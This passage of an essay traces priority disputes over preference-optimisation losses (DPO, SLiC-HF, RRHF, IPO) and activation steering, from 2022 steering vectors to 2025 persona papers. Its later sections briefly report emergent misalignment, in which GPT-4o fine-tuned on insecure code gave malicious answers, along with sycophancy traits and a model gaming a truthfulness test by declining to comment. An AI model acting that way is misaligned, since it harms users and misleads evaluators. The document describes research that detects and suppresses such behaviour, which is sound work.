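Zhao and colleagues took this loss from an earlier paper rather than deriving it from the reward objective. That paper, *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* by Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, is a Google preprint from October 2022 that shares five of SLiC-HF's six authors. It addressed a different problem. A language model's probabilities are a poor guide to quality, so a more thorough search for the most probable output can produce worse text. The team sampled several candidate texts for each prompt and used the model's internal representations to measure how closely each resembled a human-written text. They then trained the model to give the closer candidates higher probability, and called the procedure sequence likelihood calibration, or SLiC.

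The original SLiC paper compared four losses. The ranking loss worked best, improving the average score by 4.27% over ordinary fine-tuning, while the other three improved it by between 3.47% and 3.63%. The two regularisers tested, supervised training and a KL penalty, performed almost equally (4.06% and 4.09%). The researchers considered it an advantage that their similarity measure needed no human feedback. Seven months later, SLiC-HF replaced that measure with human preferences and kept the ranking loss.

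SLiC-HF comes in two versions. The "direct" version trains on the human-labelled pairs as they are, as DPO does. The "sample-rank" version trains a separate ranking model on the human comparisons, uses it to run a knockout tournament among eight of the language model's own samples, and then trains the language model on the winners and losers. Sample-rank gave the best results, but Zhao and colleagues recommended the direct version for quick experiments.

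### Both losses on one pair of answers

Suppose the original model assigns probability 0.02 to the better answer, a, and 0.08 to the worse answer, b, and that β and δ are both 1. Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but the parts of the losses that compare a with b depend only on ratios. The "push" in the table is the rate at which the loss falls as log π(a|x) − log π(b|x) rises, so it shows how strongly training favours a at that moment.

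| Point in training | π(a) | π(b) | DPO loss | DPO push | SLiC-HF ranking loss | SLiC-HF push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.39 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Late | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

At the start the model hasn't changed, so m is 0 and the DPO loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. SLiC-HF's ranking loss is 1 − log(0.02/0.08) = 2.39. By the middle row the odds of a over b have quadrupled, so m = log 4 = 1.39 and σ(m) = 0.8. DPO's push has fallen by more than half, while SLiC-HF's is as strong as before because a is still no more probable than b. SLiC-HF's push stops abruptly when a becomes about 2.7 times as probable as b, whereas DPO's keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero.

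The regulariser adds to the SLiC-HF loss throughout. If λ is 0.1 and the target text keeps a probability of 0.05, it adds 0.1 × 3.00 = 0.30. In the late row, only the regulariser still trains the model on this prompt.

The losses differ more if the original model already ranked the pair correctly, with 0.08 for a and 0.02 for b. SLiC-HF's ranking loss is then zero from the start, while the DPO loss is 0.69 and its push is 0.50, the same as for a pair that the original model ranked wrongly. SLiC-HF's ranking loss depends on how the model ranks the two answers now, and DPO's depends on how much the ranking has changed. They measure the same thing only when the original model gave both answers equal probability.

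Unlike the margin δ, DPO's β also affects how far the model can move from π₀ before the push weakens, and a small β lets it move very far. With β at 0.1, a value Rafailov and colleagues tried, the weight σ(−βm) would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 only after the odds had shifted about a million-fold (4¹⁰).

### What each team tested

Both teams compared their method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm then standard in RLHF, and both used a public collection of Reddit posts with human judgements of their summaries. The experiments otherwise had little in common.

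| | SLiC-HF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Summaries | Summaries, dialogue, film reviews |
| Largest model trained | 11 billion parameters | About 6 billion |
| Automatic judge | The team's own ranking model | GPT-4 |
| PPO comparison on summaries | Published outputs of an existing 6-billion-parameter model | A PPO model built on the same starting model |

Zhao and colleagues first measured how often their ranking model scored a generated summary above the human-written one. For a model with 770 million parameters, the rate was 45% with supervised training alone, 83% with the direct version of SLiC-HF, and 86% with sample-rank. Sample-rank with 11 billion parameters reached 96%. These figures are biased in favor of sample-rank, because the same ranking model was used to choose its training pairs.

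The human evaluations are better evidence. When raters chose among summaries from a human writer, two supervised models and SLiC-HF, they picked SLiC-HF's 73% of the time. They preferred the small SLiC-HF model to the much larger PPO model by 66% to 34% when SLiC-HF used a ranking model that compared two summaries at once, and by 56% to 44% when it used a reward model that scored them singly. The second difference was not statistically significant. SLiC-HF's summaries were a little longer, about 37 words to PPO's 33, and among summaries of similar length the two methods did about equally well.

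The direct version's loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer without leveling off. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training pairs, which other models had written. They got good results only by using the ranking model to choose when to stop training.

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task where they knew the true reward. They trained GPT-2-large, an older OpenAI model, to continue film reviews positively, and scored the continuations with a sentiment classifier. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at any given distance from π₀, even when PPO could use the true reward.

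On the Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and PPO's won 26%.

The dialogue experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. DPO did about as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, a method that takes too much computation for ordinary use. The comparison with PPO was weak because none of the settings the researchers tried made a public PPO model do better than the plain 2.8-billion-parameter model DPO had started from, so they used the 128-answer method as a stand-in for PPO.

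Each paper supports the conclusion that its own method matches or beats PPO and is much simpler to run. Neither compares DPO with SLiC-HF, and their win rates can't be compared because GPT-4 judged one set and Google's ranking model judged the other.

### What was old and what was new

The formula for π* predates the Stanford work. Rafailov and colleagues credit it to four earlier papers, starting with one by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal in 2007 on controlling robots. Two of the four, from 2022 and 2023, had already applied the idea to language models, and Rafailov and colleagues cite them for the difficulty of estimating Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952. A 2019 method called unlikelihood training had already raised the probability of one text while lowering that of another.

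The new step was to solve the formula for the reward and substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry model, where Z(x) cancels. This step is easy to underrate because it takes only a few lines of algebra. It is also easy to confuse with the closed-form solution, which Rafailov and colleagues took from others. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, calls that solution DPO's key idea.

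The paper's statement of contributions describes how the team arrived at this step. Archit Sharma started a discussion about replacing PPO with weighted regression, the family of methods that includes the 2007 paper's. Rafael Rafailov proposed a new kind of reward model in discussions with Eric Mitchell, and then derived the objective. Their paper cites neither SLiC paper. SLiC-HF instead builds on summarization research, including a 2022 method called BRIO that trained models to rank their own outputs. The two teams therefore seem to have reached the same idea from different literatures, though a reference list can't show whether anyone had heard of the other project.

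A third team, led by Zheng Yuan, released RRHF as a preprint in April 2023. RRHF scored several answers to a prompt with a reward model or human raters, then trained the language model to rank them accordingly, with a supervised loss alongside. Its ranking loss resembles SLiC-HF's with a margin of zero, so it would drop to zero in the middle row of the example above. Neither SLiC-HF nor the DPO paper cites RRHF. Within two months, three teams had published ways to learn from ranked answers without reinforcement learning. This fits Merton's account of multiple discovery well if the discovery is defined by that shared goal, though neither of the other two teams derived DPO's loss.

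### What the common frameworks show

Later papers put these methods in a single mathematical framework. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2023), whose writers included all six SLiC-HF authors, did this by treating a preference pair as a classification problem, where the task is to predict which of two answers a person chose. DPO then amounts to logistic regression, and SLiC is "almost" a support vector machine, another standard classifier, which uses a hinge loss (one that falls to zero beyond a margin).

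The main difference in the worked example is that SLiC's loss does not include π₀. Liu and colleagues therefore built a modified version that replaces log π with log(π/π₀), and described it as the support vector machine counterpart of DPO.

They also questioned DPO's use of existing pairs. The DPO formula can be fitted to pairs from any source, but the best pairs for estimating π* are drawn from π* itself. Since nobody has such pairs, Liu and colleagues approximated them by sampling from the supervised model and keeping each answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the remaining candidates. This filter keeps nearly all high-reward answers and few poor ones. A ranking model then labelled the resulting pairs, which reintroduced the separate reward model that DPO had removed.

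Their experiments compared the losses on the same 770-million-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Google's PaLM 2 preferred the trained model's text to the reference text.

| Loss | Summaries, original pairs | Summaries, new pairs | Dialogue, original pairs | Dialogue, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO: logistic, with π₀ | 67.7 | 71.9 | 24.0 | 41.0 |
| SLiC: hinge, without π₀ | 60.5 | 69.3 | 15.7 | 32.6 |
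| Modified SLiC: hinge, with π₀ | 66.6 | 70.8 | 22.9 | 38.6 |

Logistic and hinge loss differ by only 1.0 to 2.4 points once both include π₀. Adding π₀ to the hinge loss gains 1.6 to 7.2 points. Using new pairs gains 4 to 9 points on summaries and 16 to 17 on dialogue, where it matters far more than the choice of loss. When both losses used the new pairs, human raters scoring answers from 1 to 5 did not clearly favor either DPO's loss or the modified SLiC loss. DPO's loss averaged 4.02 on summaries and 3.37 on dialogue, while the modified SLiC loss averaged 3.97 and 3.60.

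So DPO and SLiC behave alike once SLiC is given the π₀ term, which DPO's derivation supplies. The result for unmodified SLiC also needs some caution, because Liu and colleagues ran a slightly different version from the original. They dropped the tournament and the regulariser, though the regulariser had made no significant difference in their tests. Their default setting also corresponds to a margin of 20, whereas SLiC-HF had used 1. With a margin of 20, the loss stays above zero until a is nearly 500 million times as probable as b.

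A Google DeepMind team offered another framework in October 2023. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed a family of objectives called ΨPO. Each member maximises

average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y comes from the model in training, y′ comes from whatever produced the data, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) and human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best model is the same as for RLHF and for DPO. People sometimes cite this paper as a unification of all the direct methods, but it doesn't cover SLiC-HF. Azar and colleagues mention SLiC-HF next to DPO in the introduction and derive only RLHF and DPO from their objective.

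They used the framework to find a weakness in DPO. The function log(q/(1 − q)) goes to infinity as q approaches 1. If every recorded comparison favours a over b, which is common when each pair has only one label, the best DPO model gives b a probability of zero however large β is, so the penalty for drifting no longer works. RLHF has the same objective and optimum in theory but suffers less in practice, because a trained reward model never reaches the infinite rewards needed to fit such data exactly.

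Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(q) = q. For a single pair the loss becomes, up to a constant factor,

(m − 1/(2β))².

IPO sets a target for the shift in the odds and penalises going beyond it. Suppose there are only two answers, a and b, the original model gives each a probability of 0.5, and people always prefer a. DPO moves a's probability towards 1 for every β. IPO moves it to 0.62 if β is 1 and to 0.99 if β is 0.1. On the pair in the worked example, with β at 1, IPO's target for m is 0.5. By the middle row m is already 1.39, so IPO would push the model back towards b while DPO and SLiC-HF were still pushing it towards a. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible answers, where it stayed near the original model as intended. They left tests on language models to later work.

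The framework that does include all three methods came in February 2024. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, whose authors include six of the seven behind IPO, wrote each loss as a function of βm:

| Method | Loss | Where the push towards a ends |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−βm)) | Never |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βm) | At βm = 1 |
| IPO | (βm − 1)² | At βm = 1, and reverses beyond it |

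IPO's β here is twice the one in the earlier formula. To include SLiC, Tang and colleagues added the π₀ term that the original lacks and dropped its supervised regulariser. They found that, with β tuned separately for each loss, the different losses reached similar trade-offs between quality and distance from π₀, in a controlled test and on summaries.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) mixes up the two DeepMind frameworks. It credits ΨPO to Azar and colleagues but defines it as a convex function of a difference in log-ratios, which is Tang and colleagues' scheme. Azar and colleagues originally applied Ψ to the probability that one answer is preferred to another.

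These frameworks show that the DPO and SLiC-HF losses differ little, but that doesn't settle whether the two methods are one discovery. Later authors also cite them together, the kind of evidence Bikard used to identify simultaneous discoveries. Azar and colleagues name both in a single sentence as ways to learn from preferences without a reward model, though only the direct version of SLiC-HF avoids using one.

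But belonging to the same family is weak evidence that two methods are the same idea. Tang and colleagues' scheme also includes three losses from older work on classification that nobody had yet used for preference optimization. If membership made methods identical, whoever found DPO would also have found those three. Logistic regression and support vector machines fit the scheme just as well, and statisticians treat them as separate inventions.

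The frameworks were also built with hindsight. SLiC fits beside DPO only after Liu and colleagues or Tang and colleagues add π₀, which they knew to do because they had read the DPO paper. In May 2023 nobody could have obtained either loss from the other by a routine change of notation. The pair would count as a simultaneous discovery under Yehuda Elkana's test, which is whether works give related answers to similar problems, but not under Don Patinkin's stricter test, which is based on a work's central message. The central message of the DPO paper is that a language model already contains a reward, and SLiC-HF contains no similar idea.

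The two teams are better described as sharing a goal and making different discoveries on the way to it. Priority therefore depends on which contribution is being claimed. Google's calibration paper of October 2022 used a ranking loss on the probabilities of whole texts seven months before DPO, and BRIO did so earlier still. SLiC-HF applied such a loss to human preferences days before DPO and weeks after RRHF. Among these papers, only DPO has the derivation that removes the reward model.

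### Variants in 2025 and 2026

Bradley–Terry assumes that answers can be ranked from best to worst, which fails if people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. In another coincidence, two teams, one led by Rémi Munos and the other by Gokul Swamy, published methods in 2024 that instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a model whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other model. Tang and colleagues cite the two papers together for this idea.

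Much of the later work keeps the form of the loss and changes where the preference pairs come from. Plain DPO is "offline", meaning it trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Iterative DPO has the model write new answers, obtains fresh preferences for them, and trains again. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, notes that iterative versions have done better on academic benchmarks. In Zhang's controlled experiments, a key factor was the separate preference model used to evaluate new answers. Zhang's method, DP3O, stays offline but trains such a model first, then transfers what it has learned to the language model.

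Rejection sampling also remains common. Developers usually generate many answers, keep those that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tune on them as if people had written them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training, and lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the developers of the Llama 2 chat models among its users.

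Both of these approaches keep a separate model to judge answers, which DPO had made unnecessary. SLiC-HF's sample-rank version already had one in May 2023, and Zhao and colleagues found that this version trained more stably than the direct one. On this point SLiC-HF, though less famous than DPO, was closer to later practice.

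## Precursor, first demonstration or name: steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to change what it writes. Every version of steering uses this kind of addition, so whether two methods are the same matters less here than it did for preference optimization. People still disagree about who invented steering, partly because "invented" can refer to four different achievements.

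A team may have published a precursor, which contains part of the idea or applies it in another setting. It may have been the first to show that adding a vector changes how a language model writes. It may have made the method practical enough for other people to use on models they cared about. Or it may have named the method or made it famous. These claims need different evidence. Credit for a name requires evidence that other people adopted it, but a precursor counts even if nobody read it.

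### Making a steering vector

The simplest recipe comes from Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*. It starts with two prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher runs the model on each prompt, records the activations just before a chosen layer, and subtracts one record from the other. The difference, h₊ − h₋, is the steering vector. The researcher then runs the model on a user's prompt, pauses at the same layer, and replaces the activations h with

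h + c(h₊ − h₋),

where the coefficient c sets the strength. The remaining layers run as usual.

Suppose that activations have only three entries. "Love" produces (3, 1, 4) and "Hate" produces (1, 2, 4), so the steering vector is (2, −1, 0). The third entry cancels because it represents something the two prompts share, such as being a single capitalised word. The user's prompt, "I hate you because", produces (1, 2, 0). Suppose also that the next word is either "lovely", whose score is the first entry, or "awful", whose score is the second. The probability of "lovely" is then σ(first entry − second entry), where σ is the function in the reward model's formula.

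| Addition | New activations | Probability of "lovely" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 2, 0) | 0.27 |
| "Love" − "Hate", c = 1 | (3, 1, 0) | 0.88 |
| "Love" − "Hate", c = 2 | (5, 0, 0) | 0.99 |
| "Love" − "Hate", c = −1 | (−1, 3, 0) | 0.02 |
| "Love" alone, c = 1 | (4, 3, 4) | 0.73 |

Adding "Love" alone helps less and introduces 4 units of an irrelevant property. Turner and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, where one prompt's activations steered less well than the difference between two prompts' activations.

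Real prompts have more than one activation vector, so Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt until the two have equal length, subtract position by position, and add the result to the opening positions of the user's prompt. They choose the layer and the coefficient c by trial, with c usually between 3 and 15. Without a steering vector, GPT-2-XL completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but with a "Love" minus "Hate" vector it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

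The two prompts need not be obvious opposites. One of the team's pairs was "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The difference between them made the model bring up weddings, even though both prompts mention weddings and subtracting one from the other could have cancelled the topic. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the method acts on something above the level of single words.

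### The precursors

Researchers were adding and subtracting meanings long before this recipe. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, then at Google, showed that arithmetic roughly worked on the word vectors their program had learned, so that Paris minus France plus Italy lands close to Rome. By 2016 researchers working on image generators could add a "smile vector" to the code for a face and get the same face smiling. Turner and colleagues cite both lines of work.

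For language models, they and others point to the Plug and Play Language Model, which a team mostly from Uber's AI laboratory released in late 2019. It trains a small classifier to recognise an attribute, such as a topic, and uses the classifier's gradients to nudge the language model's activations towards that attribute. This controls the model through its activations, but it needs repeated gradient calculations while the model writes and produces no fixed vector to reuse.

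In May 2022, Subramani, Suresh and Peters used a fixed vector in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. Subramani and Peters worked at the Allen Institute for AI, and Nivedita Suresh worked at the company Arrive Bio. They tested whether adding a vector could make the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, write a chosen sentence exactly. For each sentence, they started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it made the sentence as probable as possible, without changing the model's weights.

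Steering vectors recovered the target text almost perfectly when added in the middle of GPT-2. BLEU measures overlap with that text, and 100 is a perfect score. A vector at layer 6 of 12 scored 99.8 when added only at the first step and 100 when added at every step. The same procedure scored 34 at the input and 7 at the output. Strings of random words were harder to recover than sentences from books, so the vectors must have relied partly on what GPT-2 already knew about English.

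This first experiment is closer to storage than to steering, since each vector encodes one sentence. The next experiment is closer to steering. Subramani and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant and shop reviews, extracted a vector for each, averaged the vectors in each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They added multiples of the difference to the vector for a new review. At a multiple of 2, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is unpleasant." At 1.5, the output was a garbled repetition of the word "bitter", and they report that fluency generally suffered at high strengths.

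Subtracting, scaling and adding vectors at a middle layer had therefore all been published a year before activation addition, as had the term "steering vector". If the effect is defined as controlling a language model's text by adding a vector to its activations, the 2022 work can fairly be called the first demonstration. A narrower definition requires the vector to change what the model would have gone on to say. Activation addition does this, whereas the 2022 method rewrites a sentence that a vector already encodes. People who use the narrower definition date the effect to 2023.

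### Activation addition and its rivals in spring 2023

Alex Turner and several collaborators began with a different kind of network, which another team had trained to find cheese in a maze. When they subtracted a "cheese vector" from its activations, the network mostly stopped heading for the cheese. They posted results for GPT-2-XL on LessWrong in May 2023, and the preprint followed in August. None of the six listed an AI lab as an employer; they gave their affiliations as SERI MATS (now MATS), the University of Bristol, the consultancy Arb Research, or none.

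They claimed less than later retellings suggest. In the forum post, they acknowledged that others had already steered language models by adding activation vectors, and claimed to be the first to do it "without using machine optimization" to find the vectors. They made the same distinction in the preprint, and credited Subramani and colleagues, and a 2023 paper by Evan Hernandez and colleagues, with pioneering the general approach.

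That narrow claim holds up against the 2022 paper. Subramani and colleagues did subtract averages, but they had used gradient descent to find every vector they averaged. Turner's team took its vectors directly from the model's activations, which required one run per prompt. With this method, anyone with access to a model's activations could try a pair of prompts and see the result in moments, so the claim to novelty was also a claim to have made steering practical.

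The evidence that steering vectors worked was decent for a small model. In one test, Turner and colleagues had GPT-2-XL continue "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times with a wedding vector at each of its 48 layers in turn. At the best layer, over 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without the vector. The same kind of vector made almost no difference to the model's answers on nearly 30,000 general-knowledge questions, so it had not noticeably damaged the model. The most striking examples are weaker evidence, because the team picked the best of three completions for the forum post. They also reported failures, such as an hour's search that found no vector to make the model speak French. A reader then found one that made a smaller GPT-2 produce something resembling French, though the model could hardly write the language anyway.

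The argument about novelty started in the comments on the post. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, asked for a more thorough account of related work, though he had at first missed part of the existing one because of its formatting. He compared activation addition to "task arithmetic", a method from a December 2022 paper that subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and adds the difference to change the model's behaviour. Turner replied that activation addition changes no weights and needs no fine-tuning. Another commenter was unpersuaded, arguing that learning a direction is much like averaging to get one, that editing weights is much like editing activations, and that the whole family of methods was already familiar from image models. As in Schmookler's dispute about the telegraph, the disagreement is over whether people are crediting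 the type or the individual machine.

In June 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard published the next version, *Inference-Time Intervention*, which was meant to reduce the number of false answers language models give. They worked with LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, and with its attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, for each head to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's activations. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time.

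They then shifted only the best heads, by

α · s · d,

where d is the truthful direction for that head, s is the standard deviation of its activations along d, and α sets the strength. The shift is repeated for every word the model writes. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. A model can cheat on such a test by always declining to comment, so the main metric also rewards informative answers, and the team found that it had to trade some helpfulness for truthfulness as α grew.

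One of the directions the Harvard team tried was the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones. Activation addition does the same subtraction with two prompts instead of many examples. But the Harvard method needs labelled answers, and choosing the attention heads requires training probes, so the method as a whole still involves optimization.

The Harvard group's June preprint cites Turner's team for steering vectors chosen by hand, which at that date had been made public only in the forum post. Turner's team wrote in its August preprint that the Harvard group had developed its similar method independently. This is compatible with the Harvard citation, which shows only that the group knew of the post by the time it released its paper. The Harvard project involved thousands of labelled answers and hundreds of probes, so it was probably well under way before the post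 appeared. Preprint dates alone would put Harvard about two months ahead, but the work its preprint cites from Turner's team was published earlier.

### A new name and five years of older work

In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues gave the method a broader name in *Representation Engineering*. They used the term for any work that reads or changes a model's high-level representations instead of analysing single neurons and circuits, and they presented it as an area that was already emerging. The paper had 21 authors from the Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and six other institutions, none of them a frontier lab. Hendrycks was the last author.

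Zou and colleagues' standard method collects activations from pairs of texts, subtracts within each pair, and uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most. This "reading vector" is used both to detect the concept and to steer the model, and 5 to 128 examples are usually enough to find it. Its weakness, they note, is that it changes the activations in the same way whatever the input. They therefore also computed a separate vector for each input by running it with two opposed instructions, and trained small add-on matrices to imitate the effect. Their best results on TruthfulQA were 18.1 percentage points above the unaided model's. Much of the paper's contribution lies in applying one set of tools to honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias and memorised text.

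The paper says it builds on earlier steering work by Turner's team and by researchers at Harvard. Its related-work section does not mention Subramani and colleagues, who had coined the term "steering vector".

Yonatan Belinkov, a Technion professor who had published a review of probing in 2022, had a broader complaint. In a social media post, he called the paper important but regretted that it ignored "a large body of work on these topics" from the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) quote the post in *Mechanistic?*, a history of how the study of language models' internals split into two communities, and write that he had in mind both direct precedents and better baselines.

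The complaint is fair about one body of work but too broad about others. Zou and colleagues do discuss word vectors, concept directions in image models from 2017 and 2018, the removal of concepts from language models, and several recent papers on truthfulness. They name linear probing as one possible way to find a direction, but they omit the literature in which language researchers had been training such probes since 2016 and arguing about what the results meant. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount one warning from that literature, that badly designed probes sometimes seemed to extract more from random vectors than from a trained model's. Zou and colleagues partly guard against that mistake by insisting that correlation is not enough and by testing many of their directions with interventions.

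A few months later Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, made a related criticism in a forum post, *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*. A popular essay had described the paper's method as a way of reading a model's mind. Greenblatt wrote that for this purpose the method does roughly what an ordinary linear classifier does, and that the classifier did just as well in the paper's one apparent comparison of the two. He added that a single experiment was weak evidence about which was better.

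A member of the Representation Engineering team replied that equating the two was too simple. They said that their method usually needs no labels and depends on careful choices of task and of where in the text to read, and that ordinary probes often generalise badly and fail at control. These are reasonable points about performance, but they don't affect precedence, because an old technique is still the precursor of its improved version.

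The same team member agreed that probes are one technique within representation engineering. A name coined in 2023 thus came to cover a method that was already at least seven years old, and a newcomer can easily assume that the two arrived together. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) still uses the name for the whole field, which its abstract calls a "novel paradigm". Some researchers instead use "activation engineering", which Turner's team proposed in May 2023.

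### Larger models, and Turner's claim to foresight

In December 2023 a team that included Nina Rimsky (now Nina Panickssery), Turner and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic released contrastive activation addition, which used a large set of prompt pairs instead of a single pair. Each pair was one multiple-choice question with two different answers, only one of which showed a trait such as sycophancy. The team subtracted the activations at the answer letter within each pair and averaged the differences, which mostly cancelled the quirks of individual questions. They tested the resulting vectors on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. The vectors also changed the models' free-form answers.

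Turner announced that steering beat both fine-tuning and example prompts at controlling sycophancy, and that its benefits added to theirs. Readers pointed out that fine-tuning and steering had each reduced sycophancy in free-form answers to about zero, so the test could not show whether combining them helped. They also noted that the example prompts only showed non-sycophantic answers and did not tell the model to avoid sycophancy. The team agreed that the prompts were a weak comparison and that it needed a harder test. The clearest evidence that the benefits add up came from making models more sycophantic, which is less useful than making them less sycophantic.

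Steering became famous in May 2024, when Anthropic published a study of SAE features in its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Anthropic then let the public talk to this version, called Golden Gate Claude, for about a day, and it brought up the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects.

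The arithmetic is the same as in the other methods, and only the source of the direction is new. If a feature has strength v and direction d, holding it at v′ changes the activations from h to h + (v′ − v)d.

| First public | Work | Where the team worked | Source of the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Subramani and colleagues | Allen Institute for AI, Arrive Bio | Gradient descent for each sentence |
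| May 2023 | Turner and colleagues | MATS, Bristol, Arb Research, independent | Difference between two prompts |
| June 2023 | Li and colleagues | Harvard | Trained probes, or difference between two averages |
| October 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Center for AI Safety, universities, EleutherAI | Main component of many differences |
| December 2023 | Contrastive activation addition | Outside researchers and Anthropic | Average of many differences |
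| May 2024 | Golden Gate Claude | Anthropic | A trained SAE |

After Golden Gate Claude appeared, Turner returned to an old forum post to claim credit for predicting this. In January 2023, based on little more than the cheese vector in a few mazes, he had estimated a 60% probability that simple vector additions could change a language model's values quickly and without retraining. He also said his team's papers on mazes and GPT-2 received too few citations for their part in starting the field. A reader agreed and congratulated him.

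Turner published the forecast and its revisions in March 2023. He had lowered it to 35% on 4 March and raised it to 65% five days later, after more results and some reading of related work. Only the forecast's January date depends on his own notes. He was therefore on record two months before the GPT-2 results as thinking the idea more likely than not to work.

But Turner was wrong to describe the forecast as coming well before anyone had run steering vectors on a language model. Subramani and colleagues had done so eight months before January 2023, as his own team's post acknowledged. Golden Gate Claude is also weaker support for activation addition in particular, because Turner's team had claimed finding directions without optimization as its new contribution, and Anthropic found its direction by training a very large SAE. The demonstration does support his broader bet that adding vectors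 would work in serious models, but it made a model keep bringing up a bridge, while his forecast was about values.

A correct forecast is also not one of the four achievements. It can show insight and may explain why a team started early, but priority normally goes to people who produce a result. Turner has a stronger claim from May 2023, when his team gave other researchers a method they could try in minutes.

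### The persona papers of 2025

By 2025 researchers no longer needed to claim steering vectors as their own invention, but they were making similar discoveries with them at about the same time. In February, Jan Betley and colleagues reported "emergent misalignment". After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, the model began to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects. The obvious next step was to look for a cause inside the model, and three groups published answers between mid-June and the end of July.

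Anna Soligo and three colleagues came first, by a few days. They fine-tuned the open 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on harmful advice, then subtracted its average activations on harmless answers from those on misaligned ones. Removing the resulting direction also suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on different data. This suggested that separate fine-tuning runs produce much the same internal change.

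In a paper on persona features published on 18 June, OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o to compare the strength of features before and after harmful fine-tuning. Several features that grew stronger seemed to represent kinds of character. The most influential, which they called a "toxic persona", was typical of text by morally questionable speakers. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

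*Persona Vectors* followed at the end of July, from Anthropic's fellows programme and collaborators. The team automated the whole process of finding a vector. Given a trait's name and a short description, a language model writes opposed instructions and test questions. The vector is the difference between the average activations under the two sets of instructions. The main traits were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The team could use the vectors to flag training data likely to shift a model's character. It also found that adding an unwanted trait's vector during training left the model with less of the trait afterwards, apparently because the training no longer had to push the model that way.

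Soligo's team and OpenAI published so close together that neither can have started from the other's paper. Anthropic's fellows had about six weeks to read both, enough time to add a comparison but hardly enough for the whole project. All three were following up the same February result with tools that had been public since 2023. In the grades used for the SAE papers, this is a shared published source, roughly the situation in which Merton expected multiples. "Outside" is also a loose label here, because two members of Soligo's team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind.

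The results overlap but differ. Soligo and colleagues showed that one direction carries over between fine-tuned models, OpenAI linked the change to recognisable characters in a commercial model, and the Anthropic fellows turned the search into a routine that needs only a description of the trait.

### How well steering works now

Whether anyone has made steering practical depends on the alternatives. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares steering with other methods on hundreds of concepts, using two open Google models, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that changed activations, and fine-tuning came next. For detecting a concept rather than producing it, the difference between two averages was among the best methods. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

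Steering vectors can also be unreliable. In 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues tested contrastive vectors on many behaviours and found that the effect varied widely between inputs. For some behaviours, the vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on a large share of inputs, which an average improvement can hide. Wehner and colleagues, including Tan, list reliability among the open problems in their survey, along with steering several concepts at once and preserving the model's general abilities.

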